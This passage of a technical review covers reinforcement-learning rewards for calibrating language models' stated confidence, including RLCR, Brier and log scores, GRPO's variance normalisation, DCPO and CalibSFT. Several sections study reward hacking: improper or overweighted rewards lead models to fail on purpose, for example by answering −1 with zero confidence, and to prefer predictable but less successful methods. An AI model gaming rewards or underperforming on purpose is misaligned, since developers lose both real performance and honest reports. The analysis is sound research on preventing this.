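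If the Brier penalty is weighted too heavily, a model can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. With a penalty weight of $k$, an honest model whose answer has probability $p$ of being correct earns $p - kp(1-p)$ on average. When $k = 2$, an answer with a 40% chance of being correct earns −0.08, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that this incentive appears whenever $k$ is greater than 1. RLCR uses $k = 1$, the largest weight that avoids it.

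### Why the logarithmic score fails in its place

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but adding it to a correctness reward of 1 doesn't work. An honest model would earn

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. A surely wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model gains by giving one in place of an answer with an even chance of being right. Only answers with more than about a 65% chance of being right have an expected reward above 0. Raising the correctness reward reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a reward of $\lambda$ for being right, the slope of the expected reward is $\lambda + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is negative for small enough $p$ however large $\lambda$ is.

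Damani and colleagues showed this with an artificial task. A model was given up to five random draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1 with 0% confidence, though −1 was always wrong. Qwen2.5-7B trained with RLCR predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. When trained with the logarithmic score instead, it learned to answer −1 almost every time, for an accuracy of 0% and an ECE of 0.

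The same logarithmic reward caused no collapse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model's accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. One likely reason it didn't collapse is that the artificial task's prompt pointed out the option of failing on purpose, whereas the HotpotQA model would have had to discover it. But Tan and colleagues report that models trained on practical datasets with rewards of this kind did learn to fail on purpose on some questions.

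There is a simple test for the flaw. Suppose a right answer earns $f(q)$ and a wrong one earns $g(q)$, under a proper rule. An honest model's expected reward is $V(p) = pf(p) + (1-p)g(p)$. Since $q = p$ is already the best statement, a small change in $q$ makes no difference to first order, and the slope of $V$ is just

$$V'(p) = f(p) - g(p)$$

A higher chance of success therefore raises the expected reward if a right answer never gets less than a wrong answer stated with the same confidence. RLCR meets this condition, because a right answer gets $2q$ more than a wrong one. The logarithmic reward does not, because a model that states 10% confidence gets about −1.3 if it is right and −0.1 if it is wrong. Tan and colleagues prove that checking the lowest confidence is enough, because the reward for a right answer, $f$, rises with confidence and the reward for a wrong answer, $g$, falls.

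### Scoring confidence as a bet at every price

The RLCR reward also has an economic meaning. Suppose someone offers the agent a task at a random price $t$, with every price between 0 and 1 equally likely. The agent accepts if its stated confidence $q$ exceeds $t$. It then pays $t$ and receives 1 if it succeeds. Averaged over all prices, its payoff is

$$\int_0^q (y - t)\,dt = qy - \tfrac{1}{2}q^2$$

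Because $y$ is 0 or 1, $y^2 = y$. The RLCR reward therefore expands to $y - (q-y)^2 = 2qy - q^2$, which is twice the average payoff whether the agent succeeds or fails.

In the bet, an agent with a 70% chance of success should accept any price below 0.70. If it claims 90%, it also accepts prices between 0.70 and 0.90. Those prices come up a fifth of the time, and the agent loses 0.10 on average when they do, so its expected loss from exaggerating is 0.02. If it claims 50%, it loses the same amount by turning down profitable offers. The RLCR penalty for either misstatement is $0.2^2$, or 0.04, again twice as much.

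An agent that accepts or declines tasks at fixed stakes learns only whether its chances are above or below one threshold. Scoring its stated confidence is equivalent to testing it at every threshold at once. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the RLCR reward this way, by averaging the payoff from answering or abstaining over all risk thresholds.

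Giving some thresholds more weight produces other proper rules. If most of the weight is near 0 and 1, the result is a logarithmic score. Wu and colleagues limit the range of confidences in their version and combine it with a correctness reward large enough to avoid the flaw described above. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that favours both honesty and success is a weighted average over thresholds, plus constants that don't favour wrong answers.

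The weights also determine which mistakes are penalised most. RLCR penalises overstatement and understatement equally. Another rule scores a stated confidence of $q$ as $q$ if the answer is right and $q + \ln(1-q)$ if it is wrong, which is the average of Kalai and colleagues' threshold penalty over all thresholds. If the true chance is 70%, stating 90% lowers the expected score by 0.13 under this rule, while stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05. Stating the true chance still earns the highest expected score, but a model that can't judge its chances exactly will tend to err on the low side. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, models tended towards the mistake with the smaller penalty.

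Presenting the thresholds one at a time worked much less well in practice. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with a random threshold in each prompt, which set the penalty for wrong answers. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. A single threshold gives little information because stating 80% confidence instead of 60% changes the reward only if the threshold lies between them, whereas the averaged reward always changes.

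When Wu and colleagues used averaged rewards instead, the small model became good at choosing which answers to withhold. On a hard mathematics test, withholding answers increased its ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.81 on a log scale, compared with 0.21 for GPT-5. Each model's gain is relative to its own starting ratio, so the small model didn't necessarily make fewer errors than GPT-5. Wu and colleagues also found that PPO's value function was a strong baseline for estimating confidence, as expected of a network trained to predict the reward.

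### The RLCR experiment

Damani and colleagues started from the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B and trained one set of models on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of source text. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither, so the models often had to guess. They trained another set on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

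The RLCR models reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong and then stated a confidence. The models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correctness, only reasoned and answered. To get a confidence from these models, the researchers added a sentence at test time that asked for a number from 0 to 100. Ordinary training therefore never included the confidence statement, so any change in stated confidence was a side effect.

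The researchers tried four other ways of estimating the ordinary models' confidence. Two trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to predict whether the model's answers were right, one with a logarithmic loss and the other with a Brier loss. The third made the same prediction with a linear probe on the model's activations, and the fourth averaged the token probabilities of the answer. The next table shows the results for the models trained on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA test questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, and the other tests were six sets of questions on trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

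| Trained on HotpotQA | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other tests | AUROC, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary RL, logarithmic classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary RL, Brier classifier | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
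| Ordinary RL, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary RL, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning and reduced ECE to 0.03. It also improved discrimination, whereas calibration feedback mostly failed to improve people's discrimination. On held-out questions with missing paragraphs, its AUROC was 0.80, probably because missing evidence is an obvious sign that an answer may be wrong.

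On mathematics, the separate classifiers discriminated better than RLCR on familiar problems but worse on other subjects.

| Trained on mathematics | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other tests | AUROC, other tests | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary RL | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary RL, logarithmic classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
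| Ordinary RL, Brier classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary RL, linear probe | 72.9% | 0.65 | 0.13 | 52.5% | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary RL, token probability | 72.9% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| RLCR after imitation | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

In the last row, the model first imitated 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, which made its own analyses more specific. Its accuracy on other subjects dropped, mostly because it often found the right answer in its reasoning but then put an arbitrary number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

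Both the reward and the written analysis improved calibration, but the reward mattered more. When the ordinary HotpotQA model wrote the same kind of analysis before stating its confidence, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis.

Two other training methods did less well. In one, the Brier reward applied only to the analysis and confidence of a model already trained for accuracy, so the model couldn't increase its reward by changing its answers. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. The other method gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Its ECE was 0.31 when the prompt forbade abstaining, which fits the argument that a model learns little about the exact probability from a single threshold.

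*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends the RLCR reward to several answers, each with its own confidence. On a medical diagnosis test, the model trained this way scored 0.77 on a measure of how many correct diagnoses it found, compared with 0.65 for sampling three times from a model trained to give one answer. However, the accuracy of its top diagnosis fell from 55% to 43%.

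### Did ordinary reinforcement learning hurt calibration?

In Damani and colleagues' experiments, ordinary RL lowered ECE on the kind of question each model had trained on. It raised ECE on the other tests, from 0.40 to 0.46 after training on HotpotQA and from 0.45 to 0.49 after training on mathematics. The claim in their abstract that "ordinary RL hurts calibration" is therefore true, by ECE, only on the unfamiliar tests.

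After training, the HotpotQA model behaved as if it always stated 100% confidence. On familiar questions its accuracy also rose, which made this overconfidence harder to see. On the other two tests accuracy barely changed, so the rise in average confidence from about 93% to 100% added directly to the calibration error, and discrimination fell to chance.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the comparison with three models trained on mathematics. Each table cell gives the figures for the starting model, ordinary reinforcement learning and RLCR, in that order.

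| Model | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% / 57% / 55% | 0.54 / 0.40 / 0.22 | 0.49 / 0.50 / 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56% / 67% / 66% | 0.42 / 0.32 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.48 / 0.22 |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 33% / 59% / 52% | 0.63 / 0.35 / 0.29 | 0.44 / 0.53 / 0.28 |

In all three models, ordinary training lowered ECE on mathematics and raised it elsewhere, while RLCR lowered it on both. The effects on discrimination were less consistent. In Qwen3-8B, ordinary training raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.51 to 0.66, so outcome rewards can sometimes improve discrimination as a by-product. RLCR raised AUROC further, to 0.76. In the Llama model, however, RLCR's accuracy on mathematics was 7 points below that of ordinary training. Damani and colleagues saw little of this loss.

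Lee and Lee's own method, RL-ARC, recovered much of the lost accuracy and lowered ECE further. It asks the model for a separate confidence in its reasoning and adds penalties based on that confidence. The penalties make the scoring rule improper. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right would maximize its expected reward by stating 40% confidence. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general push towards lower confidence, which helps on tests where models are overconfident.

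### Where the trained confidence is wrong

RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests includes both overconfidence and underconfidence. The table lists the six tests from hardest to easiest for the model trained on HotpotQA.

| Test | RLCR accuracy | RLCR AUROC | RLCR ECE | Ordinary RL ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
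| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45% | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61% | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 91% | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The model was best calibrated on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was close to its 62% on HotpotQA, and worst on the hardest test, SimpleQA, and the easiest, CommonsenseQA. It must have been mainly underconfident on CommonsenseQA, because a model that is right 91% of the time can't be overconfident by 30 points. Suppose all the error on CommonsenseQA was underconfidence and all the error on SimpleQA was overconfidence. In that case, the model's average confidence was about 61% on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SimpleQA, a difference of only about 15 points, although its accuracy differed by 79 points.

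The intelligence analysts in Kelly and Mandel's study had a similar problem, becoming less confident in general after training that dealt mainly with overconfidence. But the model also learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones within a subject. Its AUROC was above 0.70 on four of the six tests, which means it could often do this even when its overall confidence was too high or too low. It was worse at judging how hard an unfamiliar subject was.

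When asked a SimpleQA question about who won an oceanography award in 2018, both trained models gave a wrong name. The ordinary model stated 100% confidence, while the RLCR model wrote that its candidate wasn't well known in the field and stated 25%. RLCR also made the model's confidences more consistent across several sampled answers to the same question. Only one answer could be right, so its confidences in competing answers should have added up to no more than 100%. They added up to about 100% on HotpotQA, but still exceeded 100% on unfamiliar tests.

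The results also depend on the model. Training OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on HotpotQA gave an ECE of 0.38 with ordinary rewards and 0.09 with RLCR. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.36 and 0.23, so it was still quite overconfident even on familiar questions.

### Forecasting real-world events

Researchers have also used scoring rules to train models to forecast real events. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and on 100,000 generated questions. The model read news headlines from before each event, gave a probability, and received the negative Brier score as its reward. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B with the logarithmic score on 5,120 generated questions about events in the news. Both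 teams tested their models on events that happened after those in the training data.

| Model and test | Reward | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, 1,265 Polymarket questions | Brier | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| Qwen3-32B, 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus | Logarithmic | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| Qwen3-32B, 500 generated questions | Logarithmic | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 |

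Before training, Qwen3-32B's Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 that results from always stating 50%, and its logarithmic score was slightly worse than that of the same strategy. After training, it beat Qwen3-235B, a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, on every measure in both tests. Qwen3-32B's result in the first row, which combines seven predictions per question, was better than that of OpenAI's o1 (Brier score 0.202, ECE 0.093) but worse than that of the market's own prices (0.151 and 0.043).

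*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) trained agents on events that hadn't happened yet. Each evening, three small open models searched the web and gave probabilities for 500 events due to resolve the next day. The system then collected the results, computed Brier rewards and updated the models. After eight days, the agents' accuracy, Brier scores and ECE had improved on a common set of 500 questions. The agents could read prediction-market prices, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to look up the odds. The system also had to discard many questions because, on average, about 36% of results weren't available at the scheduled time.

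### How predicting oneself differs

Rewards that are dangerous in question answering are safe in forecasting, because a forecaster's statement doesn't affect whether the event happens. Damani and colleagues' model, when trained on Brier rewards alone, gave worthless answers, and the logarithmic score had the same effect in their artificial task. A forecasting model can't make an event impossible, so it can raise its score only by improving its probabilities.

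Forecasting has a disadvantage, however, because each event happens only once and all the forecasts in a GRPO group are scored against the same outcome. If the event occurs, a forecast of 99% scores higher than one of 70%, even if 70% was the right probability. Only training on other events can correct this, and the way standard GRPO rescales rewards can weaken the correction. An agent predicting its own success, by contrast, can attempt the same task many times. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each question, so the mix of right and wrong answers gave direct evidence of the model's chance of answering correctly.

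But those chances change during training. RLCR raised the HotpotQA model's accuracy from 40% to 62%, so a model that learned early to state 40% and never adjusted would have ended up 22 points underconfident. Damani and colleagues suggest that continually adjusting confidence during training may help RLCR work better on unfamiliar subjects than a classifier trained on a finished model's outputs. Later training that raises the success rate without scoring confidence could also make a calibrated model's confidence out of date.

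An agent can also choose how to work, and the RLCR reward affects this choice in a way that the theorem about choosing the best answer doesn't cover. Suppose one method succeeds 60% of the time but gives no sign of whether it has worked. Another succeeds only 50% of the time, but the agent can always tell whether it has worked. With the first method, an honest agent states 60% and earns $0.6^2 = 0.36$ on average. With the second, it earns 1 on half of its attempts and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.50. RLCR therefore favours the method that succeeds less often. This happens because an honest agent's expected score under a proper scoring rule is convex in its probability of success, so knowing more about the outcome raises its average reward. The less successful method may suit a user who can reject the failures, but not one who needs as many successes as possible. In this example, the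 more successful method would earn more if the reward for correctness were above 2.4 instead of 1.

Low confidence also reduces the incentive to succeed. Under RLCR, a right answer receives $2q$ more reward than a wrong one. This difference is 1.8 for an agent that states 90% confidence but only 0.1 for one that states 5%. A rare success on a hard problem may therefore add little reward if the agent expected to fail, while an ordinary correctness reward gives 1 for any success. An agent that states low confidence before it starts has little to gain from further effort. A larger correctness reward would also help here, because it adds the same amount to the value of success at every level of confidence.

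Either effect could contribute to the lower accuracy that Lee and Lee observed. Ma and colleagues also found that this kind of joint training can reduce accuracy. The experiments don't separate these effects from ordinary optimisation difficulties. Both effects could matter more for an agent that works over many steps, because it has more chances to choose a predictable method or give up.

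## How the training algorithm can spoil a sound scoring rule

A strictly proper scoring rule determines which stated probability earns the highest average reward, but the training algorithm adjusts the model in small steps, each based on a handful of sampled attempts. If the algorithm gets the direction of those steps wrong, the model can become badly overconfident, even though stating an honest probability would earn a higher average reward.

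### Dividing by the group's spread

Bereket and Leskovec studied a model that predicts whether a chance event will happen and is rewarded with the logarithmic score. They compared PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), three algorithms that turn such rewards into advantages. RLOO compares each reward with the average of the others in its group.

| Algorithm | Advantage of prediction *i* |
|---|---|
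| PPO | reward − the value function's estimate |
| RLOO | reward − mean of the other rewards in the group |
| GRPO | (reward − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group |
| GRPO without the division | reward − mean of the group |

On average, the PPO and RLOO advantages move the policy in the direction that raises the expected reward. GRPO without division by the standard deviation does the same, because in a group of $G$ predictions its advantage is $(G-1)/G$ times the RLOO advantage. Only that division can change the direction.

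It does so because all the predictions in a group concern the same event and share its outcome. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model predicts 70% in half of the group and 90% in the other half. The table shows the advantage of predicting 90% under the logarithmic score.

| | Event happens (70% of the time) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
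| With the division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without the division, predicting 90% instead of 70% gains a little when the event happens and loses over four times as much when it doesn't, so training favours the honest 70%. The division makes the gain and the loss equal, and because the event happens more often than not, training then favours 90%.

This isn't peculiar to the logarithmic score. Let a stated probability $q$ earn $f(q)$ if the event happens and $g(q)$ if it doesn't. For honesty to be best at every true probability, a smooth score must satisfy

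$$q f'(q) + (1-q)\,g'(q) = 0$$

so $g$ falls $q/(1-q)$ times as fast as $f$ rises. At 90%, an extra point of confidence costs nine times as much in a miss as it earns in a hit, and this imbalance is what deters exaggeration. Now suppose a group's predictions lie close together, with mean $\bar q$ and standard deviation $s$. The standard deviation of the rewards is about $f'(\bar q)\,s$ if the event happens and $|g'(\bar q)|\,s$ if it doesn't. Dividing by these cancels the imbalance. If the true probability is $p$, the expected advantage of prediction $q_i$ becomes

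$$\mathbb{E}[A_i] \approx (2p-1)\,\frac{q_i - \bar q}{s}$$

This favours the higher predictions in the group when $p$ is above 50%, however high the average already is, and the lower ones when $p$ is below 50%.

Bereket and Leskovec describe the result as a feedback loop. While the model's predictions are spread evenly from 1% to 99%, the rewards vary equally whether or not the event happens, so dividing by their standard deviation does no harm. Once the predictions begin to cluster around a true probability of 70%, the rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for having confidently predicted it. The predictions then rise, which widens the gap between the two standard deviations and shrinks the penalty further.

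### Two experiments and a simple fix

The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own random probability of a "yes". A minimal model chose one of 99 probabilities for each category. GRPO trained it to answer 99% wherever "yes" was more likely than "no", and 1% everywhere else. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether turning down one gene in a real CRISPR experiment would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells.

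| | ECE, artificial questions | AUROC, artificial questions | ECE, CRISPR data | AUROC, CRISPR data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

All four algorithms predicted the more likely outcome about equally well, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Clipping made no difference, even with very tight limits. On the CRISPR data, GRPO's reward on validation questions began to fall early in training. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO at the same late step as the other algorithms to see the effect of continued training. Stopping early would have given a less overconfident model.

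Leaving out the division fixes the problem. Liu and colleagues had already proposed this for a different reason, because the division makes a question's weight depend on its difficulty.

### When each attempt has its own outcome

Unlike these forecasters, an agent that predicts its own success may succeed on some attempts in a group and fail on others. Bereket and Leskovec didn't test this case, but a calculation suggests that the division can cause overconfidence here too. Suppose a model is trained with the RLCR reward on groups of eight attempts, and it answers a question correctly 90% of the time. It states 90% confidence on half of its attempts and 100% on the rest.

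In 43% of groups, all eight attempts succeed. The reward is then 0.99 if the model stated 90% and 1.00 if it stated 100%, and the division turns this difference into advantages of about −1 and +1. Another 38% of groups contain exactly one failure. That failure gets an advantage of about −2.6 whether the model stated 90% or 100%, because the other seven rewards are nearly equal, so the extra penalty for overconfidence disappears. Only the remaining 19% of groups, which have at least two failures, can penalise the higher number, and they are too rare to offset the push towards 100%. Larger groups weaken the effect. With 32 attempts per question, as in Damani and colleagues' experiments, all would succeed only 3% of the time.

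Some developers discard groups in which every attempt has the same outcome. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in most of the training runs they report in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Discarding these groups removes the strongest push towards 100%, but the remaining attempts no longer reflect the model's overall success rate. In the example above, the model succeeds on only 82% of them.

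### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using GRPO with a plain correctness reward. On the 30 competition problems in AIME24, the model's mean token confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They define this measure as the product of all the token probabilities in a response, but that product would be much lower for a long solution, so the figures are probably per-token averages. Over five mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 46% to 57% and the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.44 to 0.37. Stated confidence seems to have risen too, because accuracy plus ECE, which roughly equals mean stated confidence when a model is overconfident, rose from 90% to 95%. AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.53.

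Ma and colleagues argue that adding a calibration term to the reward sets up a conflict with accuracy. For one question, let $a$ be the model's success rate and $\bar c$ its average confidence over all the responses it might give. The calibration loss $\ell(\bar c, a)$ penalises the gap between them. The argument assumes that the model is overconfident on this question and that its right responses have higher confidence, on average, than its wrong ones. Making right responses more likely then raises the average confidence, while improving calibration requires lowering it. In symbols, with $y$ for the correctness of a response and $c$ for its confidence, the two gradients have the inner product

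$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \bar c}\,\text{Cov}(y, c)$$

Under the assumptions, both factors after the minus sign are positive, so the gradients point in partly opposite directions. The inner product uses the Fisher metric, which measures a change to the model by how much that change alters the probabilities of the model's responses. The formula is exact if the model can adjust the probability of each response independently, but a neural network's shared parameters generally prevent this.

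The proof also treats the success rate as fixed when it differentiates the calibration loss, although training for accuracy raises it. Suppose a model answers 40% of attempts correctly, with 90% confidence in its right answers and 80% in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 84%, so it is overconfident by 44 points. If its accuracy rises to 50% and nothing else changes, its average confidence rises to 85% and its overconfidence falls to 35 points. With a squared loss and a success rate that can move, the inner product is

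$$2(\bar c - a)\,\bigl[\text{Var}(y) - \text{Cov}(y, c)\bigr]$$

This is never negative for an overconfident model, because the average confidence in right and wrong answers can't differ by more than 1. The conflict therefore exists only if the calibration term ignores the improvement in accuracy.

Even if the conflict is real in practice, it is compatible with Damani and colleagues' theorem that RLCR's calibration term doesn't reduce accuracy. The theorem describes the optimal policy, whereas Ma and colleagues' result concerns the direction of a single update to an overconfident model. The conflict they describe disappears once the model is calibrated, because $\partial \ell / \partial \bar c$ is then zero. But their training runs lasted only about 120 steps, and a model that stops training before reaching the optimum can be less accurate than it would have been without the calibration term.

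Shared credit is another reason calibration might improve slowly. Suppose a model writes the same correct solution twice and states 90% confidence the first time and 30% the second. The RLCR rewards are 0.99 and 0.51. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training favours the first copy of the solution over the second, although they are identical. Such errors tend to cancel over many attempts, but they make learning noisier.

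### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

Ma and colleagues' method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), avoids shared credit by giving the solution tokens an advantage that depends only on correctness and the confidence tokens one that depends only on the confidence reward. The model can't improve its confidence score by changing its answer, so it has no incentive to fail on purpose.

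The confidence reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of the attempt's outcome (1 or 0) and the success rate of its group of $G$ attempts. The group's success rate is a less noisy estimate of the model's chance of success on the question than a single outcome, because averaging over $G$ attempts divides the variance by $G$.

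If the single outcome were the only target, this reward would not be a proper score, because absolute error rewards rounding every probability to 0% or 100%. GRPO's division creates the same incentive to round even when the score is proper. A model that rounds this way can still have a low ECE if its yes-or-no judgements are mostly right, but it can't express intermediate doubt.

The statement that minimises absolute error is the median of the possible targets, so using the group's success rate as a target changes the best statement. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. With groups of eight and the group's success rate as the only target, its best statement is 75%, or six successes out of eight. With DCPO's equal mixture, it is about 81%. Both are much closer to the true 70% than 100% is. With squared error, the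 best statement would be exactly 70% either way. Ma and colleagues prove that their method leads to the right average confidence, but the proof assumes a strictly proper score, which their reward isn't.

On AIME24, DCPO had an accuracy of 41.6% and an ECE of 0.188, compared with 32.8% and 0.224 for RLCR. Ordinary GRPO had an accuracy of 40.0% and an ECE of 0.515 when prompted to state its confidence. Ma and colleagues sampled each of the 30 problems four times, so DCPO's lead over RLCR is about 11 correct answers out of 120. On LiveCodeBench v5, one of their programming tests, accuracy was 31.4% for DCPO and 26.7% for RLCR, with nearly equal ECEs.

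They also removed parts of the method and measured the averages over the five mathematics tests.

| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Full DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Target without the attempt's own outcome | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| Target without the group's success rate | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| No separation of the two rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Separation mattered most. If the target leaves out the attempt's own outcome, it is the same for right and wrong answers to a question, so training does less to teach the model to detect signs that a particular attempt has gone wrong. ECE was 0.038 on the easiest test but 0.433 on AIME25. The effect of the group's success rate is less clear, because removing it barely changed ECE and the two-point loss of accuracy may be due to chance.

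Two other teams have since compared the same methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B, using training problems from the same collection. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the ECE of stated confidence.

| | Ordinary reward | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, five mathematics tests | 57.4%, 0.37 | 56.5%, 0.14 | 60.8%, 0.13 |
| Wang and colleagues, eight mathematics tests | 64.2%, 0.32 | 65.3%, 0.14 | 64.7%, 0.12 |
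| Fan and colleagues, seven mathematics tests | 70.6%, 0.20 | 68.2%, 0.16 | 72.2%, 0.22 |

RLCR was less accurate than ordinary training in two comparisons and more accurate in the third. Ma and colleagues' comparison also depends on the prompt, because the ordinary model scored 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence. DCPO was at least as accurate as ordinary training in all three. But in Fan and colleagues' runs, which averaged three random seeds, its calibration was worse than RLCR's and no better than ordinary GRPO's. Separate rewards therefore seem to protect accuracy more reliably than they improve calibration.

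### Habitual confidence values

A scoring rule can improve a model's stated confidence only if the model also samples other confidence values for comparison. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%. The confidences clustered at a few high values whether the answers were right or wrong.

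Such habits slow learning because the expected push on a number is proportional to how often the model already writes it. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right but writes "95%" in 99 of 100 attempts and "40%" in the other. Under the Brier score, "40%" scores 0.30 better on average, but the expected push towards it is only 0.003, about a twenty-fifth of what it would be if the model wrote the two numbers equally often. If attempts are sampled in groups of eight, "40%" appears in fewer than 8% of groups, and the other groups provide no evidence that it is the better number.

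In an RLCR run on Qwen3-8B, the model became better calibrated on average, largely by switching between the confidence values it used most often. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only about 10 points lower.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, fine-tunes the model before reinforcement learning starts. They sampled 50 responses to each training question and replaced each stated confidence with the average of the question's success rate and the response's own outcome, a target similar to DCPO's. They then selected equal numbers of examples for each of 100 confidence values and trained the model to imitate the confidences in all the examples but the reasoning only in the correct ones.

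| | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR alone | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The three most common confidence values accounted for 68% of the model's responses to mathematics problems after RLCR alone, but 21% when CalibSFT came before RLCR. CalibSFT also lowered average ECE and raised average AUROC when Wang and colleagues combined it with DCPO and three other methods.

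Imitation alone made the model underconfident on easy problems, because the examples covered all confidence values equally. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, it answered 95% of questions correctly but had an ECE of 0.31, which fell to 0.03 after RLCR. The combined method uses more training than RLCR alone, which may explain some of its advantage.

### Reading out a confidence instead of writing one

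Fan and colleagues argue that the problem is having the model write a number at all. The model samples the number as it samples any other text, and this randomness raises its average penalty. If the right confidence is 70% and the model writes 60% half the time and 80% the other half, its average Brier penalty is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote 70%. It can avoid this extra penalty by always writing the same number in the same situation, but then it explores even less. The reward also doesn't show whether the number should go up or down. If the model answers correctly with a stated confidence of 50%, the algorithm receives only the penalty of 0.25. It gets no signal that 60% would have been better until the model samples 60%.

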